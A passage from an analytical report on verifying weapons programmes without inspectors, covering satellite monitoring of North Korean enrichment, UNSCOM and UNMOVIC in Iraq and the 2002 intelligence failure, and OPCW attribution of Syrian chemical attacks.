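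North Korea then supplied the confirmation when state media published photographs of Kim's visit to a new enrichment plant on 3 June 2026. Five days after the visit, Grossi said the interior was consistent with what the agency had observed of the building, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. The IAEA compared the photographs with satellite images taken before the walls and roof hid the interior, and in a report dated 28 August it identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment facility. The photographs showed cascades on both floors, and the agency calculated that the building could hold up to 28 of them, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). The agency could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade contained, how well they performed or how much they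 ran, according to Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026).

The agency also reported signs that a new annex at Kangson had been operating since January 2026. It had observed the annex's construction in early 2024, and the first signs of operation came nearly two years after the shell was finished. On 18 November Grossi announced another extension, this time to the original Yongbyon plant. Builders had started in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Private analysts had reported the work before Grossi's announcement, with the specialist outlet NK News publishing its own findings in September, according to Zwirko's *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (2026).

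### Counting weapons nobody has seen

In August 2026 US President Donald Trump said North Korea had 57 nuclear weapons. The next day the South Korean defence minister told parliament that the arsenal was usually estimated at around 80 to 120, then said the figure came from a private research institute. The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026) reported both statements. SIPRI estimated that, as of January 2025, North Korea had about 50 assembled warheads and enough material for up to 40 more.

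Estimates of North Korea's arsenal differ partly because some count finished warheads and others count how many warheads the available fissile material could make, which also depends on how much goes into each one. Governments rarely help narrow the range, because their own figures are secret and South Korea and the United States worry that publishing a number would look like recognizing North Korea as a nuclear power.

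The amount of material is also uncertain, although less so for plutonium. In 2010 Hecker estimated 24 to 42 kg of plutonium, enough for four to eight simple bombs. In March 2026 South Korea's unification minister estimated that North Korea might have extracted about 100 kg over 30 years, including 16 kg in the previous year. The Institute for Science and International Security considered 4 to 6 kg reasonable for the 2025 reprocessing campaign, about a third of the minister's figure for that year.

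For uranium, analysts estimate how much enrichment the plants could do and then guess how much they have done. They measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which express the effort needed to separate isotopes. *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) cites an estimate by VERTIC, a London-based verification research group, that total capacity, including the new plant, is about 90,900 kg SWU a year, or roughly 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium. At 90% enrichment, that is about 13 of the IAEA's significant quantities a year.

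A simple calculation gives a similar capacity. In 2010 Hecker's hosts told him that their six cascades could do 8,000 kg SWU a year, or about 1,333 each. Financial News gives 12 cascades for the original Yongbyon plant after its expansion, an estimated 24 for Kangson, and up to 28 for the new plant. At the 2010 rate, those cascades, up to 64 in total, could do up to about 85,000 kg SWU a year.

The result depends on several things nobody outside North Korea can check. It assumes that every cascade is full and running all year. If the new plant is not yet operating, the total falls by more than two-fifths. Centrifuges better than those of 2010, or a plant that outsiders have missed, would raise it. Some of the capacity may also go to making low-enriched fuel for the light-water reactor. Even as imagery improves, the range of the stockpile estimate keeps widening, because each year without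 inspectors adds another year of unmeasured production.

### Did outside monitoring work?

The case that monitoring from outside North Korea gave governments plenty of time to respond rests mostly on the new building at Yongbyon. The IAEA told its Board about the building within six months of the first excavation, and a year before Kim toured the finished plant. It also saw the light-water reactor start up and the annex at Kangson appear.

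Critics can argue that monitoring from outside gave warning but prevented nothing. In 2010 North Korea had enough plutonium for perhaps four to eight bombs, and outsiders knew of one enrichment plant. It now has several enrichment plants and probably dozens of weapons. Its diplomats say the IAEA has no right to interfere in a nuclear-armed state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The critics are right about the outcome, but monitoring is only partly to blame for it. Satellites cannot shut down a centrifuge hall, and governments had to decide how to respond to the warnings they received. They responded mainly with sanctions, and Russia's veto in 2024 ended the UN panel that tracked violations. Earlier warning about the new building would probably have changed little. It might have mattered more for the 2010 hall, which governments learned about only when North Korea chose to reveal it,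 after the plant was finished.

Satellites should also be compared with the actual inspectorate, which stayed at Yongbyon for eight years of the freeze and did not find the enrichment programme. North Korea's plutonium production stopped in those years because its government had agreed to stop it, and the inspectors could verify that it had. The inspectors' great advantage was in measurement. Hecker noted that people or instruments inside the centrifuge hall could easily determine whether it was producing reactor fuel or bomb material. That matters more than the size of the hall's roof, and satellite images cannot show it.

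The IAEA's success in 2026 also owed a good deal to North Korea's wish to show off its arsenal. Satellite images showed the building's outline, but the IAEA identified the building from photographs that state media had published. On all six of Hecker's trips to North Korea before November 2010, officials and technical specialists denied that the country had any enrichment programme. That month, North Korea showed him the Yongbyon hall, which outside monitoring had missed since construction began in April 2009.

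## Judging a country without inspectors, then sending new ones: Iraq, 1998 to 2003

Four years after UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, American intelligence agencies judged that the country had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. All three judgments were wrong. This was the opposite of the mistake in North Korea, where outsiders missed an enrichment plant. The agencies had much more information on Iraq than satellite images, because UNSCOM had spent over seven years there and knew its factories in detail.

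### What UNSCOM had in place

UNSCOM's disarmament teams searched Iraq for prohibited weapons left over from before 1991, while its monitors watched factories, laboratories and missile units to make sure Iraq did not resume its weapons programmes. Iraq refused to accept the monitoring plan until November 1993, and resident teams began work at a centre in Baghdad over the following year and a half. The figures below come from UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998) and its January 1999 assessment of the monitoring system. Türk and van Walsum (1999), the Slovenian and Dutch ambassadors to the UN, had that assessment circulated with their *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands*.

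| Field | Resident staff | What they covered | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 6 | 63 sites and over 2,000 tagged missiles | 74 cameras |
| Chemical | 14 | 120 sites regularly, 52 others occasionally | 30 cameras and 23 air samplers |
| Biological | 11 | Over 250 sites | Tags on about 1,330 pieces of equipment |
| Imports | 5 | About 60 notified deals in six months | None of their own |

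About 700 visiting experts a year supported the residents, along with American U-2 and French Mirage aircraft. UNSCOM's budget was only about $35 million a year because governments paid most of the inspectors' salaries and supplied the aircraft and sensors free.

UNSCOM monitored missile production at about 50 "check points" instead of watching every workshop. These were stages that critical parts have to pass through before anyone can assemble a missile. Inspectors used a camera over a machine that shapes combustion chambers, for example, to count the parts it made and estimate how many missiles Iraq could build. Suppliers and Iraq also had to notify the UN of any sale to Iraq of equipment with a possible weapons use, and inspectors then visited the declared factory to check that it had arrived.

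Most of this monitoring depended on staff in Baghdad, and the information stopped when they left. The air samplers collected traces of chemicals, but inspectors had to change the cartridges every four weeks and analyse them in a laboratory at the monitoring centre. The Christian Science Monitor's *How UN 'Inspects' An Iraq Site* described how the cameras sent their pictures to the same centre by microwave.

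The system also had weaknesses while it was running. Inspectors could examine up to a tenth of the tagged missiles on each visit, with at most three visits a year, so a full round took more than three years. UNSCOM therefore estimated that it might need up to three years to discover a small number of illegal modifications. It did not expect to catch design work or early prototypes even at known sites, because Iraq would have time to remove the evidence before a team arrived. The monitors also could not determine whether Iraq had kept old weapons. UNSCOM had left that search to the disarmament teams, so it would end if Iraq stopped those teams and let only the monitors stay.

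### The crises of 1997 and 1998

Most of the access disputes involved the disarmament teams, which by then were investigating how Iraq hid things and wanted to enter its security services' buildings. On 29 October 1997 Iraq announced a ban on American inspectors, and on 13 November it ordered them to leave. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, withdrew most of the other inspectors too, leaving nine staff in Baghdad. Butler said at a briefing that every day since the announcement had harmed the monitoring effort (United Nations, 1997). The Security Council had already expressed concern that Iraq was interfering with the monitoring equipment.

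The inspectors returned later that month, and the dispute shifted to access to Saddam Hussein's palaces. In January 1998 Iraq blocked a team led by the American Scott Ritter, whom it accused of spying, and in February it refused to give inspectors free access to all presidential sites. With American forces ready to strike, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and agreed a memorandum under which a special group would inspect the palaces, according to Deseret News' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998). Access improved for a while. In May, Butler reported enough progress for the Council to lift its travel ban on Iraqi officials.

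On 18 July inspectors at Iraq's air force headquarters found a document listing the chemical munitions Iraq had used during its war with Iran in the 1980s. An Iraqi official took it from the chief inspector before anyone could copy it. On 3 August Butler proposed four more weeks of intensive work. Iraq's deputy prime minister insisted that Butler instead report at once that Iraq had no prohibited weapons left. Butler replied that UNSCOM did not have the evidence to say so, and the talks ended.

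On 5 August Iraq stopped all disarmament work but announced that monitoring could continue. In practice it limited the monitors to places it had already declared, and on 23 September it turned a team away from an undeclared site. The Council then suspended its reviews of sanctions until Iraq reversed its decision. The suspension penalized Iraq but also removed its nearest prospect of sanctions relief. Iraq's complete halt on 31 October ended the monitoring too. UNSCOM's staff left on 11 November and returned on 17 November, after Iraq backed down and promised full cooperation.

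Butler had to report on whether Iraq kept that promise. In *The Iraq Crisis*, Butler (1998) acknowledged that most monitoring inspections had gone ahead with Iraq's cooperation and that teams had entered every undeclared site they tried to enter except one, which an Iranian opposition group occupied. But Iraq answered only one of UNSCOM's 12 requests for sets of documents, and the 64 pages it sent did not seem to contain what the inspectors had asked for. It also set conditions that kept a disarmament team out of a Ba'ath Party headquarters, and it had emptied other buildings before inspectors arrived. Butler concluded that Iraq had not cooperated fully.

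This was an accurate judgement on "full cooperation". It was less useful for deciding what to do next, because a monitoring system that mostly worked was still running in Iraq, and the American and British response ended it. Butler delivered the report on 15 December. UNSCOM evacuated its staff the next day and never went back. Operation Desert Fox, four days of air strikes, began on the night of the evacuation.

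### Intelligence collection through UNSCOM

Three weeks after the bombing, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services. American officials confirmed part of this. UNSCOM had wanted to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons. According to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999), in 1996 and 1997 UNSCOM's inspectors carried commercial receivers that picked up coded radio traffic among the forces closest to Saddam, and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis.

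In a press report that Global Policy Forum reprinted, Ritter said that the United States took over the operation in April 1998 with Butler's approval and had largely automated it by July. The intercepts then went straight to the US National Security Agency, which passed only some of them back to UNSCOM, according to The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*. The United States therefore decided what UNSCOM could see from an operation that UNSCOM had originally controlled.

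In March 1999 the Washington Post reported a second, more damaging operation. American technicians had installed relay equipment in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to Baghdad. Unnamed officials told the newspaper that the technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* explained that this information had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate and that UNSCOM reportedly did not know about the antennas. Annan, Butler and Butler's predecessor Rolf Ekeus all denied knowing of such an operation. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that a White House spokesman said everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether it had hidden the operation from UNSCOM.

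American officials had a reasonable defence of the radio intercepts. UN resolutions asked governments to help UNSCOM with information, and the Iraqi units that guarded the weapons secrets also guarded the president, so anyone listening for information about the weapons would also hear about him. That overlap also gave Iraq a reason to object. Press reports said the intercepts helped the United States choose targets for the December strikes, including Saddam's sleeping quarters. If the Washington Post's account is right, the defence of the intercepts does not apply to the hidden antennas.

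Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* says the spying reports may have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. They also made Iraq's old accusations, which Washington had always rejected, look at least partly true. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and in February Butler announced that he would not seek another term. The inspectors had already left when the scandal broke, and after the air strikes Iraq refused to discuss readmitting anyone until the Council lifted sanctions. The scandal therefore did not stop the inspections, but it made it much harder for UNSCOM's supporters to argue that the same organisation should return. UNSCOM had left itself open to this by relying on a few governments for staff, sensors and maintenance. Iran later accused the IAEA of leaking information, with different evidence.

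### A new inspectorate with nowhere to inspect

On 30 January 1999 the Security Council set up three panels on Iraq under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim. The disarmament panel had 20 members, 14 of them from UNSCOM and the IAEA. Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, reported that inspectors had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's prohibited programmes. UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of 819 imported long-range missiles and for the destruction of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. The IAEA saw no sign that Iraq had nuclear weapons or a practical ability to make the material for them. The panel was least confident about biological weapons, because Iraq had never given a credible account of that programme.

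The panel acknowledged that complete verification of a whole country might be impossible, and left governments to decide how much doubt to accept. It proposed combining UNSCOM's two jobs by having monitors take over the remaining disarmament questions, with the right to go anywhere. Wherever possible, the monitors would work for the UN rather than be on loan from governments. These changes addressed the gap in the monitoring system and the spying scandal. The panel had no solution to the larger problem of getting Iraq to agree, and passed it to the Security Council.

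The Council adopted most of this in resolution 1284, which created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) and gave it UNSCOM's assets and archives. The vote on 17 December 1999 was 11 to 0 with four abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999). China, France and Russia, three of the five permanent members, were among those abstaining. Iraq could see that they were unwilling to vote for the new regime, and it refused to let UNMOVIC in.

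For nearly three years UNMOVIC's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, gave the Council quarterly reports about preparations. Iraq stopped sending the declarations it was required to send every six months, and handed over the backlog only on 1 October 2002. The IAEA kept working on Iraq from outside the country, but later wrote that this had been "no substitute for on-site inspections" (IAEA, 2003).

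Iraq announced on 16 September 2002 that it would readmit inspectors, as the United States threatened to invade. On 8 November the Council adopted resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply and gave inspectors immediate access to any site, including the palaces. Inspections resumed on 27 November.

### What the new inspectors found

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before its withdrawal on 18 March 2003, and the IAEA carried out 237 at 148 sites, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Together they carried out 968 inspections in 16 weeks. UNMOVIC visited 88 sites that no inspector had seen before, and the IAEA visited 27. UNMOVIC (2003) reported to the Council that in its first three months its teams always arrived without notice, got in promptly almost every time, and saw no convincing evidence that Iraq had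 known they were coming.

Much of the inspectors' early work was making up for four years without inspections. At each site UNSCOM had known, they had to work out again what every building was for, check the old tags and put on new seals. In *Report by Hans Blix*, Blix told the Council in February that this was helping to close the gap in knowledge, though UNMOVIC still did not know "every cave and corner" of the country.

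The clearest violation concerned missiles. Iraq had declared the Al Samoud 2, but UNMOVIC concluded that its range exceeded the 150 km limit and supervised the destruction of 72 of the missiles before inspections ended, leaving 25. It also discovered 231 illegal engines designed for an anti-aircraft missile. The chemical and biological finds were small. They included 14 empty rocket warheads that could have carried chemical agent and at most a litre of an ingredient for mustard gas. UNMOVIC found no mobile weapons laboratories, and the IAEA found no evidence of a nuclear weapons programme.

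Interviews were the weakest part of the inspectors' work. They asked to see 54 Iraqi scientists in private and managed to interview 14. They left before they could talk to people who Iraq said had helped destroy its anthrax.

### How missing records became missing weapons

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had hidden from UNSCOM. It did this without inspectors present, although resolution 687 required them, and it kept or handed over few usable records. UNSCOM spent years trying to verify the destruction afterwards. The sum was similar to the IAEA's for nuclear material:

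unaccounted for = (declared production and imports) − (declared use) − (destruction that inspectors could confirm)

The result measures missing evidence. It equals the quantity of weapons that still exist only if the declared figures are right and inspectors have confirmed every act of destruction, and neither was true in Iraq. In the assessment that Türk and van Walsum circulated, UNSCOM warned that its balances were often based on totals that Iraq had declared and nobody had verified.

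The R-400 aerial bomb shows how the number of weapons unaccounted for could change while the arsenal stayed the same. Iraq said that it had filled 157 of these bombs with biological agents and destroyed them in 1991. UNSCOM dug up 24 at the place Iraq named, which left 133 unaccounted for. In early 2003 Iraq excavated more of the site with UNMOVIC watching, which raised the total recovered to 128 and left 29 unaccounted for.

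Other gaps came from conflicting records. The air force document that Iraq seized in July 1998 indicated that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, which left about 6,000 bombs unaccounted for. They might have still been in storage, or one of the two records might have been wrong.

UNSCOM had good reason to make Iraq explain such gaps. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either prove Iraq still had weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, because Iraq controlled the records and the witnesses, and the Council had given Iraq the duty to disclose. Requiring Iraq to account for its weapons was a sensible rule for deciding whether to lift sanctions, but a poor guide to what Iraq still had, because inspectors would find the same gap whether Iraq had kept 500 bombs or had blown them up and lost the paperwork.

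In June 2003, after the invasion, Blix said in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that weapons might still exist, but that nobody was entitled to conclude that they did merely because they were unaccounted for (Blix, 2003). He added that governments could not be confident that Iraq had disarmed while it failed to account for them. He also noted that inspectors had made no significant finds of weapons for many years. This was consistent with either complete destruction or very good concealment.

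American analysts concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons. The fullest account of how they reached this conclusion is the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential panel led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman. The analysts had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq had then hidden a biological programme from UNSCOM for four years. Given this record, they hypothesised that Iraq still had hidden weapons, a hypothesis the commission considered reasonable. Over time they began to treat it as a fact and to require evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. When they found evidence against it, some of them took it as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding its weapons.

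The best-known example is a set of high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy. Most agencies thought they were for uranium centrifuges. Iraq said they were for rockets, and their dimensions and material matched those of rocket tubes it had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts called the explanation a cover story, and after that nothing Iraq said about the tubes could count in its favour.

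The agencies combined these judgements in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, their joint assessment for policymakers. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons and published its main findings in 2004.

| Subject | October 2002 estimate | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Programme under way again, with a weapon possible by the end of the decade | No attempt to rebuild it after 1991 |
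| Chemical | Production resumed, and a probable stockpile of up to 500 tonnes | No substantial stockpile and no credible sign of new production |
| Biological | Weapons, and mobile plants to make the agents | No stockpiles and no mobile plants |
| Missiles | Ranges beyond the UN limit | Confirmed |

The only major judgement that the agencies got right was about missiles, which Iraq tested in the open and UNMOVIC could measure.

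### How much the loss of inspectors explains

Losing the inspectors left the agencies short of information. The United States had no embassy in Iraq and often had to run its human sources from a distance, and the WMD Commission found that it collected "precious little" about the weapons programmes in the years before the war. A later review for the CIA found that the analysis relied heavily on old information, most of it from before the inspectors left in late 1998. Nearly everything the agencies believed about Iraq's supposed mobile biological plants came from a single informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. With no inspectors in Iraq, nobody could visit the places he described.

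Analysts were already suspicious of Iraq before inspections stopped. In 1997, with UNSCOM at full strength, they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a nuclear weapon, though they said they could not tell whether that period had begun. By March 2003, after inspections had resumed, UNMOVIC and the IAEA had visited hundreds of sites and found no stockpiles, but the invasion went ahead. The absence of inspectors made a bad estimate easier to believe, but it doesn't explain why governments kept believing it during four months of inspections.

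The inspections had left some grounds for suspicion. In 1997 and 1998 UNSCOM recovered about a dozen artillery shells full of mustard agent at a former storage site, and the agent was still 94 to 97% pure. Iraq had said that it lost 550 such shells and that their contents would have decayed. Laboratories also found traces of the nerve agent VX on warhead fragments that Iraq said had never held a chemical agent. Iraq was plainly still giving false accounts in 1998, which justified more inspections but not an estimate of up to 500 tonnes.

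Historians also disagree about whether a better estimate would have prevented the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides them into a security school, which holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to remove a threat from weapons and terrorism, and a hegemony school, which sees the war as a way to preserve and extend American power. More time for UNMOVIC might have changed the decision if the security school is right, but the inspectors' findings would have mattered much less to an administration pursuing hegemony.

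### Why a disarmed state kept obstructing

The analysts also made a strong argument that a government with nothing to hide should have no reason to obstruct inspectors while sanctions ruined its economy. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains why Iraq obstructed them. Its leaders had to decide how much to reveal about their past weapons programmes. Continued denial would keep sanctions in place, but further admissions might too, because each one would prove that Iraq had lied before.

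In August 1995 Hussein Kamal, the general who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then turned over a large cache of documents and made its most important disclosures since the Gulf War. UNSCOM learned that Iraq had misled it for four years, and had to revise favourable conclusions it had already given the Council. It stopped taking Iraq's word and began investigating how the concealment had worked. UNSCOM had little choice, but from Baghdad's point of view, greater honesty had brought tougher inspections and no relief from sanctions.

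Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991 made the dilemma worse. It had destroyed them partly to avoid admitting to them. When it later wanted credit for destroying them, it had neither the weapons nor convincing proof of their destruction.

Braut-Hegghammer also points to principal-agent problems, in which subordinates did not do what the leadership wanted. *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's summary of a Braut-Hegghammer seminar, reports that Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995 but Iraqi officials kept acting as if they had something to hide. The Iraq Survey Group found that only a handful of advisers knew about some of the decisions to destroy weapons and halt nuclear work. An official who worked for a dictator and was unsure what the country still had would have been safer telling inspectors too little than too much.

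Iraq also had secrets that were not about weapons of mass destruction. In late 1998, inspectors entered a former headquarters of its Special Security Organization and found it empty. The missing files might have concerned prohibited weapons or the president's personal protection, and Iraq had reason to hide both, given what the United States was doing with the radio intercepts. Iraq's obstruction was therefore weak evidence that it still had weapons, although it did breach the Council's resolutions.

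### Did sanctions keep Iraq disarmed?

Sanctions appear to have worked during the years without inspectors. In 1993 most American agencies had predicted that Iraq would quickly speed up its nuclear work if sanctions ended, and especially if inspections stopped. Inspections stopped for almost four years, but sanctions remained, and Iraq did not restart the programme. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq's ability to enrich uranium had progressively decayed since 1991. A nuclear programme needs specialised equipment that Iraq would have had to buy abroad, so import controls probably did much to prevent a restart.

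Sanctions alone cannot explain the absence of biological weapons. By its own account, Iraq had once made 2,200 litres of a toxin in small glass jars, and the Amorim panel believed that it still had the knowledge and ordinary equipment to make biological agents quickly and in quantity. Sanctions could not remove that ability. If Iraq produced none in four years without inspectors, its leaders must have chosen not to. Sanctions may have influenced that choice, because Iraq wanted them lifted and a discovery would have ruined its case. The threat of another attack may also have influenced it. Iraq had also destroyed its stocks in 1991, when UNSCOM had only just started work and sanctions were less than a year old.

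Iraq's missile program is the strongest evidence against the idea that the controls worked by themselves. Iraq could lawfully build missiles with a range of up to 150 km, so it had factories, engineers and an excuse to buy parts. It imported prohibited gyroscopes in 1995, when UNSCOM was still in Iraq and able to catch it. By 2003 it had deployed a missile that exceeded the range limit and had imported 380 engines while declaring only 131. Sanctions were in force the whole time, but it took UNMOVIC's inspectors to find the undeclared engines.

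## Investigating without the host's consent: chemical weapons in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and stayed in it. Unlike Iraq, which kept all inspectors out for nearly four years, Syria let OPCW inspectors into some places while its air force dropped chemical weapons on others. The OPCW therefore had to investigate one of its own members, usually without access to the towns that had been attacked.

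### A stockpile surrendered under threat

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin landed in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States and its allies threatened air strikes. To avert them, Syria agreed under Russian and American pressure to join the Convention and hand over its chemical weapons, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). It acceded on 14 September. Two weeks later the OPCW's Executive Council set a much faster timetable than the Convention's and let inspectors visit almost any site that another member linked to the programme. The Security Council made these terms binding the same day in resolution 2118.

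Syria declared a stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes, mostly ingredients that it had not yet mixed into finished agents, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017*. By June 2014, ships had carried the last of the chemicals due for removal out of the port of Latakia. The chemicals were then destroyed on an American ship and at plants in several countries. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. Syria gave up all of this within a few years, during a civil war, but only because it had declared these items.

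### Gaps in the declaration

In April 2014 the OPCW's Technical Secretariat set up a Declaration Assessment Team to check whether Syria's chemical weapons declaration was complete. The team interviewed Syrian officials, asked for records and took samples at declared sites. Laboratories found traces of nerve agents and their ingredients in places where Syria had declared no such work. Syria amended its declaration many times in response, but the new versions raised new questions, including one about some 2,000 chemical bombs that Syria said it had converted to conventional use.

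By May 2026 the Secretariat had raised 26 issues and resolved seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved possibly large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria had not declared or that inspectors had not verified.

Missing paperwork could explain many of the gaps that UNSCOM found in Iraq, but it could not explain traces of an undeclared nerve agent.

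In 2021 Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert. The OPCW would not send the team without that expert, so the regular consultations stopped. Going ahead would have shown Syria that it could remove the most knowledgeable inspectors, but by refusing, the OPCW gave up the access it still had.

No member requested a challenge inspection, which would probably have added little because the 2013 decisions already gave inspectors the right to visit suspected sites. But the inspectors lacked safe roads and a cooperative government, and Syria could have emptied a building before they arrived.

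### Collecting evidence from outside

The OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission in April 2014 to establish whether attackers had used chemical weapons in particular incidents. The following month, gunmen ambushed its convoy on the way to a rebel-held town. Afterwards, the mission investigated attacks in opposition areas mainly from neighbouring countries.

Doctors, rescue workers and survivors travelled abroad to give interviews. Investigators questioned them separately and compared their accounts of the time, the aircraft, the smell and the symptoms. They also checked where and when photographs and videos were taken. Witnesses from a town under bombardment are seldom neutral, so the mission gave their accounts more weight when physical evidence supported them.

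OPCW inspectors normally collect a sample themselves, seal it, and send parts of it to at least two laboratories. This creates a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled the sample. When local rescue workers collected soil or metal and carried it across a border, the OPCW's record began only at the handover. Investigators had to reconstruct the earlier handling from interviews, photographs and labels, and the paperwork alone could not rule out tampering. Blood was often better evidence, because sarin binds to proteins in the body and leaves traces for weeks, and investigators could take blood from patients who had reached hospitals abroad.

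Sarin can also contain clues to its origin. Syria's programme stored the two main ingredients, an alcohol and a compound called DF, separately and mixed them shortly before use. The reaction releases a corrosive acid, so Syria added hexamine to absorb it. DF also contains impurities that depend on how the factory made it. The OPCW had access to DF from the stock Syria gave up, so laboratories could look for the same impurities in samples from attack sites. A match connects the sarin to a production method and perhaps to a stock, but does not identify who used it. Chlorine is harder to trace because many countries make it for water treatment and industry.

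Investigators can identify the type of a munition from the dimensions, welds and filling caps of its fragments. Engineers who know the weight of a gas cylinder and the strength of a concrete roof can simulate which speeds and angles of impact would have made a particular hole, and whether the cylinder could have fallen from a helicopter. Dispersal models use the amount of gas, the weather and the layout of the building to estimate where the air would have become lethal. Investigators then compare these estimates with where rescuers found the victims.

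### Who could name the attacker

The Fact-Finding Mission could report that an attack had involved sarin, but it had no mandate to say who was responsible. In August 2015 the Security Council gave that task to a Joint Investigative Mechanism run by the UN and the OPCW. By October 2017 the mechanism had attributed four attacks to the Syrian government and two to Islamic State. The deadliest of the four was a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017.

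Russia rejected that finding, partly because the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had used samples supplied by opponents of the government. The objection was reasonable as to the custody of those samples, but the Syrian government had also supplied samples from the town, and laboratories found sarin and hexamine in them too. Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the mechanism, which ended in November 2017.

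The United Kingdom and other governments then took the matter to the OPCW's Conference, where every member has one vote and none has a veto.

| Date | Body | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2015 | Security Council | Create the joint mechanism | 15 to 0 |
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Extend it for a year | 11 to 2, 2 abstentions; Russian veto |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend it for a year | 11 to 2, 2 abstentions; Russian veto |
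| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend it for 30 days | 12 to 2, 1 abstention; Russian veto |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW Conference | Let the OPCW identify attackers | 82 to 24 |
| 9 July 2020 | OPCW Executive Council | Give Syria 90 days to correct its declaration | 29 to 3, 9 abstentions |
| 21 April 2021 | OPCW Conference | Suspend Syria's voting rights | 87 to 15, 34 abstentions |

The Secretariat used its new power to create the Investigation and Identification Team, which could examine cases the joint mechanism had not reported on. Opponents denied that the Conference could grant this power. An official paper circulated by the United Nations (2020) described the team as imposed on the OPCW by Western countries, against the Convention and its principle of consensus.

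The objection about consensus is weak. Under the Convention, members should seek consensus, but the Conference can decide matters of substance by two-thirds of those voting, and 82 of the 106 votes, more than three-quarters, were in favour. It is less clear whether the Secretariat may assign blame. The Convention requires inspectors who investigate alleged use to report anything that might identify the origin of the weapons, but it does not mention a permanent team for naming the attacker. Supporters could reply that inspectors who trace a bomb to its origin have already largely identified the attacker.

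### Three attacks on Ltamenah

The team started work in June 2019 and published its *First Report* the following April (OPCW (2020)). It examined three attacks on Ltamenah, a rebel-held town in Hama governorate, on 24, 25 and 30 March 2017. The Fact-Finding Mission had already concluded that sarin was probably present in two of them and chlorine in the other. Syria refused to cooperate with the team, which never visited the town.

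Al-Bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria* quotes the OPCW team's findings. At about 6:00 on 30 March, a Su-22 jet from Shayrat airbase dropped an M4000 bomb containing sarin on the south of the town, affecting at least 60 people. The team reached a similar conclusion about 24 March, when sarin affected at least 16 people. At about 15:00 on 25 March, a helicopter from Hama airbase dropped a cylinder through the roof of the hospital. The cylinder burst and released chlorine, affecting at least 30 people.

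For the sarin attacks, the team had several independent kinds of evidence. Witnesses described the aircraft, and flight data helped the team work out which planes had been in the air. Metal fragments fitted the M4000, a type of bomb Syria had developed to carry chemicals. The team also found a chemical component that linked the sarin to the government's production, as Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* reported.

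Each piece of evidence had a possible innocent explanation. Somebody could have contaminated the soil or brought old fragments to the crater, and rebels could in theory have stolen government sarin. But the rebels had no jets, and to clear the government one would have to suppose that somebody had obtained sarin of the Syrian type, found parts of the right bomb, and used both when witnesses and flight data placed Syrian jets overhead.

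The evidence for the hospital attack was narrower. Investigators could not link the chlorine to a government stock, so they relied more on the cylinder, the damaged roof and the helicopter to attribute the attack. Only the government and its allies were flying helicopters there.

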